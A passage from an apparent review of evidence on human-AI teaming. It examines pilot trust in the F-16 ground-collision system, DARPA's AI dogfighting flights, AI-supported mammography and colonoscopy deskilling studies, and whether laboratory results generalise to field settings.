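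### Why trust rose

By the third year, about two thirds of the pilots had still never experienced an activation, yet all of them trusted the system, so most must have based their trust on something else. Lyons attributes much of it to stories. The first save, of an F-16 that was about to hit the ground in Syria, made the news in February 2015. He describes a video of a student's rescue as the "tipping point" in the second year, and by the third year it was "kind of legendary". A later save of a student and an instructor, also on video, "sealed the deal".

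Stories about the system spread through official channels as well as in squadron bars. The Arizona student and his instructor went to Edwards Air Force Base in California at NASA's request, and an Air Force Reserve Command article describes their meeting with the squadron that had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after a pilot from that squadron who died in 2001 in an F-16 that did not have the system.

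A video of a rescue can be a poor guide to reliability, because it is more memorable than hundreds of uneventful flights or a few pointless interruptions. But pilots also got better information from training. The Air Force added the system to its curriculum and told pilots to practise with a related function, which they switch on themselves to make the aircraft recover. This let them feel the manoeuvre without first being in danger.

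Two chevrons on the pilot's display also warn that an activation is approaching, which makes the system more predictable. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which they dive and fire at targets on the ground. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that the chevrons could change how pilots flew. They might help pilots judge a safe dive, but they might also encourage pilots to keep diving until the chevrons nearly meet, using up a margin they used to leave. Measuring which happened would require flight data from before and after the chevrons were introduced, since a questionnaire about trust would not show how pilots flew.

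Nuisance activations affected trust less than one might expect. Concern about a new kind grew in the second year, but trust had become very high by the third, when a fix was still on its way. Lyons explains that the problem did not hurt trust more because pilots understood it, could predict it and could do something about it. Unexplained interruptions would probably have damaged trust more.

The study cannot separate these causes. The saves, videos, training and technical fixes all came within the same few years, and there was no comparison group of squadrons that had the system but not the training. The researchers also passed their findings to engineers, who improved the system. This helped the pilots but weakened the study's internal validity, because the system changed while it was being studied. The Air Force could have learned more by staggering the training across squadrons, though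 commanders might reasonably have refused to delay anything that could save a life.

"Very high" trust is also not necessarily well calibrated. The system relies on satellite navigation and a terrain database, and a pilot who trusts it completely may be poorly prepared when either is wrong. The published results describe opinions about the system much better than what pilots do when it fails.

### Counting the saves

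AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is the laboratory's own, and the page is undated. Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary repeated those figures when announcing a contract for Israel's F-16s. The counts probably differ because the higher one is more recent.

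Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. There is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have crashed. A distracted pilot might have looked up in time, although the system waits so long before acting that few could have recovered unaided. A count of saves also leaves out how often the system interrupted pilots needlessly and whether any aircraft crashed despite it. AFRL states that the system "can prevent 98 percent" of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but this is an estimate of capability, and a dozen successes can't confirm it when the number of failures isn't stated.

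Still, these are lives saved in service, which no simulator could have shown. The evidence came slowly because such crashes are rare, even in a fleet of more than 600 equipped F-16s. The Air Force had to approve the system before it had any of this evidence. According to an Air Combat Command article, an official named Mapes used past accidents to argue for it, calculating that every dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

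### Automation or a teammate?

Auto-GCAS is arguably automation, not a teammate. It has one manoeuvre, takes no part in planning the mission and has no information about what the pilot is trying to do. Of the five things that Lyons and his co-authors require of a team, it clearly has only the authority to act. The chevrons give some warning of its next move, but the pilot cannot discuss anything with it, and on most flights it does nothing. Lyons himself describes the subject of the field study as "automation trust".

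The study is therefore poor evidence about coordination or shared planning, but much better evidence about how professionals come to accept a machine that can overrule them and how its reputation spreads through a workforce that rarely sees it act. Those questions will also arise with drone wingmen, and many pilots will have heard about their successes and failures before flying with one.

An agent that learns or receives frequent updates may be harder to trust in this way, because old stories will describe a machine that has since changed. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about future autonomous teammates. The pilots compared their role to a parent's. They would feel responsible for an immature agent's behaviour and might forgive an unethical act, but would lose trust if a mature agent did the same. The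 pilots had mostly not yet worked with such agents, so their opinions may change with experience.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The agents in Air Combat Evolution fit the definition of a teammate better. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the programme to develop AI that could handle a dogfight (close-range combat) while the pilot directs the wider battle. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, similarly separates the immediate choice of tactics from the long-term strategic effect in its public slides on AI in air combat.

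In August 2020 DARPA held a public tournament in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The contest favoured the program in some ways. The simulation gave it the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors, and a collision had no consequences. The program made head-on gun attacks that pilots may not practise in training because they are so dangerous. It could outfly a good pilot under those rules, but the result was weak evidence of how it would perform in a real fight.

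In early December 2022, developers loaded the programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and flew it several times over several days at Edwards. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. The team still simulated the opponents and weapons so that it could test real aerodynamics without risking a second aircraft.

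DARPA did not publish the size of those differences. Cooke and colleagues published the synthetic drone pilot's scores with software partners and with people, which showed how much worse it did with people, but there is no such pair of numbers for the X-62A. An official quoted by AFRL calls it "critical" to fly the agents to check how live flight differs from the simulator, which suggests that developers do not consider the simulator sufficient.

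In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot, in what DARPA describes as the first such dogfights in the air. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. Engineers can load a new agent and fly it within hours because the X-62A's safety trips disengage the experimental software if the aircraft leaves set limits.

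Fast updates help development but make the results harder to interpret. The software changed greatly between the first flight and the last, so the 21 flights did not all test the same agent. Even if they had, an agent that failed dangerously on one flight in a hundred would have about an 81 per cent chance of completing all 21 without such a failure. The dogfights are better evidence for safe testing than for safe use, because the crew was careful, safety pilots were aboard and the aircraft was designed to catch the AI's mistakes. The base's account nevertheless describes them as proof that this kind of AI can be used safely.

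They also provide limited evidence about teamwork, because the pilot in the other F-16 was the agent's opponent. The safety pilots worked with the agent only by supervising it.

### Measuring a pilot's trust in flight

Researchers on the programme studied trust more directly in other experiments. In trials at the University of Iowa that DARPA described in 2021, a pilot in the back seat of a training jet managed a battle on a screen while an AI appeared to fly the aircraft. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls, in a partial Wizard of Oz experiment. The researchers tracked where the back-seat pilot was looking, and the programme also used pilots' interactions with the AI's interface to measure trust.

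Recording how often pilots look up from the screen has an advantage over a questionnaire, since it tracks behaviour from moment to moment without interrupting the flight. If pilots keep looking up to check what the aircraft is doing, they probably don't trust the AI to fly it. But pilots who rarely look up may be busy or relying on the safety pilot, rather than trusting the AI. To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers would have to test whether pilots check more often when the AI is more likely to fail.

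*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to guide pilots' attention and trust in a partly autonomous cockpit without adding much to their workload. It treats monitoring as something to balance against the pilot's other duties, which seems right, because a pilot who constantly watches the AI gains little from it.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone could watch the 2020 tournament, so its result does not depend on DARPA's word. The flight evidence is much harder to check. ASDNews' *USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) also gives the figures of 21 flights and 100,000 lines, but it is a press release from Lockheed Martin, a partner in the work, so it is not independent confirmation. The reports of the 2022 flights come from the sponsor too, and officials did not publish who won the 2023 dogfights.

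Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024. Journalists from the Associated Press and NBC watched on condition that they not report the flight until it was over. They could confirm that it took place, but a single flight arranged for a senior official is little evidence of how often the AI makes mistakes.

Secrecy is justified here because an enemy could exploit knowledge of how the agent fights and when it fails. US defence documents state who may read them, and the public sees only those that an official has cleared. But clearance may depend on the result. If officials release successes more readily than failures, the public record will make the programme look better than it is, even if everything published is true.

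The Auto-GCAS study is more open, but it has similar gaps. Ho and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal. The yearly trust levels come from Lyons's slides, which give descriptions such as "moderate to high" instead of average scores. His team also sampled 70 F-22 pilots at Air Combat Command's request, but he reports only the F-16 results. The team gave data on activations in service to "various stakeholders", while other researchers have only the approximate percentages. AFRL helped develop the system it was studying, so an independent analysis of the activation data would be especially useful.

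### Flying with autonomous drones

The next step is for pilots in one aircraft to direct agents flying others. In a 2025 exercise, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones, and later that year an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone from a tablet in the cockpit. Prototypes of two drones designed to accompany US fighters also made their first flights in 2025. The Air Force and the manufacturers announced these flights as successful demonstrations. They establish that pilots can direct such drones, but not how well the teams would cope with jammed communications or a drone that misinterpreted an order.

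The X-62A is still used for this research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes work to let the aircraft test agents with several types of operational sensor. This should narrow one of the largest gaps between the 2020 tournament and a real fight, because agents will have to act on what the aircraft can detect.

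The better evidence on how pilots react to several drones at once still comes from simulators. Lyons and colleagues asked experienced fighter pilots to monitor four simulated drones, one of which was unreliable. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that one bad machine would lower people's trust in the others, but the researchers found no evidence of this, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. The unreliable drone did increase the pilots' workload. Lyons cautions that this is one study and needs replicating. The pilots' experience may have helped them judge each drone separately, but a wrong judgment in the simulator could not have hurt anyone.

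In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, the US Navy instructor Mark Jbeily argues that aviators must be able to trust drones as much as human wingmen, and that they will have to fly with drones to build that trust. The Auto-GCAS study is a workable model for measuring whether these flights build trust. Researchers could survey and interview squadrons before their drones arrive and every year afterwards, this time following the same pilots. Squadrons will probably receive the drones at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group without withholding a safety system from anyone.

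## Two long-running medical cases: mammography and colonoscopy

In the F-16 study, researchers returned to the same community of pilots for three years but mostly recorded opinions. Researchers in two fields of medicine have instead measured results that a single session could not have shown. In Swedish breast screening, they waited about two years to see which women developed cancers that screening had not caught. In Polish colonoscopy clinics, they checked how well doctors worked without AI after the doctors had begun using it regularly.

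In both cases an AI marks suspicious areas in an image and a doctor decides what to do about them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the evidence that AI helps with such tasks is strongest in these two fields, because researchers have tested it in both with randomised trials. The open questions are more about judgment and skill than about the rejected photographs and slow uploads in the Thai clinics.

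### How a score decided who read the image

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI could pick out the images that most need a second reader.

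In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without the software's marks on suspicious areas, then switched the marks on. If an examination was in roughly the top 1 per cent for risk, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

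Lång and colleagues published a table of results by score for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group. It omits 306 women whose examinations the software failed to score.

| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks | Women | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

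Designers usually try to stop a machine's output from biasing people, but Lång and colleagues hoped to use the bias. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms on the first group and look harder at the second. The risk is in the top row of the table, where radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for every cancer they detected and nobody checked their work. If they became careless, the cancers they missed could go unnoticed until the women felt a lump months later.

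A computer assigned each woman to a group after her images had been taken. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did. Sixteen radiologists, all at one unit in Malmö, read images from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

### Cancers found at screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites and only 172 declined to take part, so the participants closely resembled the women who ordinarily attend. After the first 80,000, the researchers checked whether cancer detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000, a rate at which they could have stopped the trial. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

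*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all participants. The last three rows of the table come from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

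| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 | |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
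| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

With AI support, radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women's results that AI support saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time. They assumed that radiologists read 50 examinations an hour in both groups, so the true saving would be smaller if checking the AI's marks slows them down.

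The benefit may have grown during the trial. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones suggests that radiologists with AI detected about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened later in the trial, compared with 6.1 per 1,000 screened earlier. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more as follow-up tests confirmed its warnings. Their explanation is plausible, but chance could easily produce a rise of this size. The registry may also have added some cancers to the earlier group after the interim count.

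### Why the trial waited two years

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some breast cancers, particularly low-grade ones that have not spread, would never have caused harm, and a woman who has one detected may be treated unnecessarily. The early results from MASAI were fairly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. But a tumour's type is only a rough guide to what it would have done if left alone.

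Interval cancers are better evidence. These are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. They make up around 30 per cent of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow too fast for screening to catch, some are invisible on a mammogram, and others were visible but the radiologist missed them. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes them as more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers detected at screening, which is why programmes treat their rate as a key measure of quality. Since most are found because of symptoms, a programme cannot lower the rate by detecting harmless tumours.

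Counting interval cancers takes time because Swedish women attend screening every 18 months to two years. A cancer missed in December 2022 might not cause symptoms until late 2024, and the researchers allowed another six months for it to reach the cancer registry. They published the final results in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman enrolled. The trial also needed 100,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of more than a fifth, because there are fewer than two interval cancers per 1,000 women.

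The trial found AI-supported reading "non-inferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. The ratio of interval cancers with AI support to those without it was 0.88, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.2. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer in the trial, roughly 82 against 93, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more cautiously calls the 12 per cent reduction non-significant. For a programme short of radiologists, however, nearly halving the readings without a serious loss of safety is already useful.

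The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because it rises even if the additional tumours detected are harmless. Radiologists in the AI group detected 338 of about 420 known cancers. That was 76 more than the control group detected, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Random allocation should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the remaining 65 probably have counterparts in the control group that had not caused symptoms by the next screening. Some of those may have grown larger and harder to treat by then, while others might never have caused harm. Results from the next screening round would help distinguish the two. If the AI led to earlier detection of dangerous cancers, radiologists should find fewer advanced ones in the AI group.

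Earlier studies of stored images had suggested a larger effect. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, for example, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI on the previous mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. Studies with the version used in MASAI found that 45 per cent of interval cancers had scored 10 at the preceding screening. However, a high score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist recalls the woman and further tests find the cancer. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues credit this selectiveness with keeping false alarms low, but radiologists may also have dismissed some correct warnings. A study of stored images cannot measure how often that happens.

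### Polish doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, software that marks possible growths on the live video raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

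In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the same doctors when the marks are absent. Four Polish centres joined a trial of AI in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on, so every doctor continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared records of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

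Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. It fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as possible deskilling. They suggest that doctors who regularly use AI to look for polyps come to rely on it and become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. They cite a laboratory experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking polyps. If doctors keep that habit when working without AI, they could miss polyps at the edge of the screen.

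Even under this interpretation, "deskilling" may be too strong a word. It would be surprising if a few months' part-time use of an AI had removed a fifth of an ability that doctors built over decades. Attention can change much faster. A doctor used to the AI's marks may search less thoroughly without them but still be able to search well. The result for the patient would be the same, but a reminder or a warm-up session might fix inattention, while lost skill would need retraining.

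The practical harm is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after (difference −0.002, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03). Doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths, but the interval is wide relative to the rate, so a substantial change in either direction is possible. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that most research on AI in colonoscopy measures such intermediate outcomes, and that the effect of AI on cancer cases and deaths remains unknown. Colonoscopy does not yet have an equivalent of MASAI's result on interval cancers.

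### Other explanations for the fall

After AI arrived, patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without it, but the comparison between earlier and later patients was not randomized. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

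The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection because older people have more adenomas, while the share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 per cent, which would raise it. Adjusted for sex and for being 60 or over, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Budzyń and colleagues argue that more frequent sedation should also have raised detection, but sedation made no clear difference in their own data. Adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for 35 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 40 per cent after.

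The workload changed even more, from 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones. Doctors may also have hurried, although their total workload probably rose by less than these figures suggest because they were no longer doing screening. The best check for hurrying would be the time they spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, but the researchers had no data on this.

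Budzyń and colleagues consider a general drift in skill unlikely over such a short period, given how experienced the doctors were. They accept that regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain the especially large falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates. It explains the overall fall less well, because detection dropped at the other two centres too. Similar data from Polish centres that had not introduced AI would have been very helpful. If detection had also fallen there after the screening programme stopped, AI would be an unlikely cause.

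Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded in the same journal in December 2025, in a letter with the same title as the study. They prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless provided hospitals preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Their account might well describe what good doctors do with the attention they save. But the Polish study did not measure whether anything else improved, and with AI switched on the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no more than before AI was introduced.

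In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That is fair, because the evidence is strong enough to justify an expensive trial but not to justify telling hospitals that AI makes doctors worse.

The three also argue that randomised trials can make AI look more useful than it is. Doctors in these trials often treat patients both with and without AI, and if using it makes them worse on the days without it, the control group does badly. In Poland, anyone who saw only the later period would think that AI had raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, although the rate had been 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The same objection could apply to MASAI, because its radiologists also read for both groups, but there is no sign that their unaided reading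 got worse. They detected 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI during the trial, the same as the programme's usual rate beforehand.

### The 2026 follow-up in Norway

The most direct follow-up so far is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), by Pedersen, Yuichi Mori and colleagues. Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

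| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The odds ratios comparing the period after AI use with the period before it were 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced doctors and 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues report observing neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

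This doesn't refute the Polish result. The lower limit for the experienced doctors, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed. They averaged the whole final phase, so they could have missed a dip in the first few weeks. They also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so if AI makes doctors miss mainly very small growths, their study could not have detected it.

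The less experienced doctors did their final-phase colonoscopies, on average, almost two years after they joined the study. Ordinary practice over that period could have offset a loss caused by the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to say much about any of those three.

Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced and that the doctors with the highest detection rates improved faster. In a longer study, deskilling has more time to appear, but doctors also have more time to learn, change their methods or see different patients. Extending a study helps only if it has a comparison group that undergoes the same changes.

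### Testing the arrangement and testing the person

MASAI measured what happened to patients under a complete arrangement of software, reading rules and radiologists. Because the trial assigned women at random, the arrangement very probably caused the difference in detection, but the trial cannot show which part of it was responsible. The software's marks may have led radiologists to the extra cancers, or high scores may have made radiologists look harder. Before dropping either feature, a programme would need another trial.

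MASAI was also not designed to test how well radiologists could work alone after years of AI support. The software failed on 342 examinations during the trial, and radiologists had to read those without it. Lång and colleagues warned that if trials show AI to be safe, people may come to rely on it too much over time. A programme could therefore match MASAI's results in its first year and still become less able to cope when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues did test how doctors performed without AI after a period of using it, in colonoscopy, but their design leaves the cause of the result uncertain.

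Under the distinction that Shi and colleagues draw, both studies provide evidence about how doctors take advice, not about coordination in the narrow sense, because the doctor cannot explain anything to the AI or ask it to look again. The nearest thing to teamwork in the Swedish data is the meeting at which two radiologists settle a difficult case. Such meetings followed 3.8 per cent of examinations with AI and 3.7 per cent without, which suggests that the AI did not create more doubts for colleagues to resolve.

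Researchers who study closer forms of teamwork can still borrow from both designs. MASAI tested the division of labour using an outcome that matters to patients rather than a score at the end of a session. The Polish study adds the idea of regularly taking the agent away. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals routinely schedule practice without AI and audit performance with and without it separately. An equivalent study of drone crews would have a crew fly with a synthetic pilot for several months, replace it with a human, and compare the crew with one that had never had a synthetic pilot.

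A trial that combined the two approaches would randomise doctors or whole clinics, because a doctor carries any change in habits from one patient to the next. Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without, in random order. The usual analysis of a crossover trial assumes that the effect of the first period has worn off before the second begins. Here researchers want to measure that lingering effect, so they would have to test doctors repeatedly after switching the AI off to see how long any loss lasted.

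## Whether laboratory results hold in the field

The Swedish and Polish studies took years and still left important questions open, so organisations will often have to judge an agent on laboratory evidence. Critics tend to assume that such evidence is a poor guide to real work, but researchers can test this assumption. Psychologists have compared laboratory and field results for more than 200 effects, and other researchers have measured AI's effect on programmers both in set exercises and in their own jobs.

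### What an artificial experiment can show

Some experiments don't need to resemble the world. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that critics who call an experiment artificial often misunderstand its purpose. An experiment can test what a theory predicts under artificial conditions, even if nobody ever meets those conditions at work. It can also show that something is possible, even if it rarely happens. Sometimes the artificial setting strengthens the conclusion. If rested volunteers with one screen and no other duties fail to notice that their agent has frozen, a tired crew with several other jobs will probably do no better.

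An experiment on human teams illustrates both the defence and its limits. Hagemann and Kluge (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving in Teams*, had pairs of people fight simulated forest fires in two scenarios of at most 15 minutes each. Pairs who liked working collectively performed better, apparently because they coordinated better. This supports a theory about why such people make good teammates, and the support does not depend on how real the fires looked. However, trust had no relation to coordination or performance, and that result depends heavily on the setting. Half an hour gives two people little reason to trust or distrust each other, so the result is almost no evidence about firefighters who have depended on each other for years.

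Mook's defence therefore works for an experiment that tests a mechanism, provided the mechanism has time to operate, but not for one used to predict how much an agent will help a hospital or how often a crew will miss the agent's errors. The defence does not cover much of the research on human-machine teams because, as O'Neill and colleagues complained, experimenters often did not test mechanisms. Those experiments produce only a score on one testbed with one agent. Anyone who uses that score to advise an airline is making a prediction, and needs evidence that such predictions tend to come true.

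*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on laboratory research on aggression, argues that the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions, rather than how lifelike the setting is, affects whether a result generalises. A student who feels responsible for a simulated patient may behave more like a nurse at work than would a nurse who treats an expensive simulator as a game. The article also maintains that whether a result generalises is an empirical question.

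### Laboratory and field effects across psychology

The first broad comparison of laboratory and field results was encouraging. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared 38 pairs of laboratory and field effects and found a correlation of 0.73. They concluded that the laboratory had generally produced truths rather than trivialities. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Leaving out one possible outlier, he found almost the same correlation, 0.71, but the larger sample let him break the result down into subgroups.

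| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large effects | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small effects | 0.47 | 23% |

Of 215 effects, 30 changed sign between the laboratory and the field, so that, for example, something that helped people in the laboratory harmed them in the field. Small effects changed sign most often. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a little random error can push a small positive number below zero. Social psychologists studied more small effects than industrial-organisational psychologists, who study people at work, and this explains part of the gap between the two fields.

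A high correlation means that effects which are relatively large in the laboratory tend to be relatively large in the field, but their sizes can still differ. Suppose three kinds of training raise scores by 10, 20 and 30 points in a laboratory and by 1, 2 and 3 points at work. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the gains at work are only a tenth as large. Mitchell's data contain large differences between laboratory and field effects. The average effect was 0.17 in both settings (on a scale from −1 to 1), but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so an effect of average size could easily double in the field or disappear.

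The correlation of 0.89 that Mitchell found between laboratory and field results in industrial-organisational psychology may not hold for research on human-machine teams, although the subjects are close. Results varied a lot even within a subfield, and laboratory studies of how people evaluate performance predicted field results less well than laboratory studies of other workplace topics. Mitchell could also include only subjects with enough field studies to compare, and research on human-machine teams has too few. His pairs are averages over many experiments, so a single experiment with ten crews is a less reliable guide than his figures suggest. He warns that even a large correlation may not justify an expensive programme.

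Some effects are stronger in the field than in the laboratory. *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (Bell, 2007) pooled studies of how members' abilities, personalities and values relate to their team's performance. In laboratory studies, mental ability and emotional intelligence mattered, while personality had negligible effects. In field studies, some traits, including conscientiousness, were strong predictors. This may be because conscientiousness mainly affects work that people could neglect for weeks without anyone noticing. If so, employers who relied on laboratory tests lasting an afternoon would wrongly ignore it, and experiments on agents could likewise miss qualities that matter only over time.

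### From a set exercise to programmers' own work

Programming with AI gives a more direct test, because researchers have studied it in both settings. Early assistants, which suggested the next few lines of code, were closer to tools than teammates. Newer agents write whole changes by themselves for a person to check.

The best-known early result comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a very simple web server as fast as possible, and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, an assistant made by the company where two of the researchers worked. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and the others 161, a saving of 55.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 89). Timing ended when the program passed 12 tests that participants could see. The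 researchers did not measure the quality of the code and said that the benefit might differ on other tasks, particularly in large shared projects.

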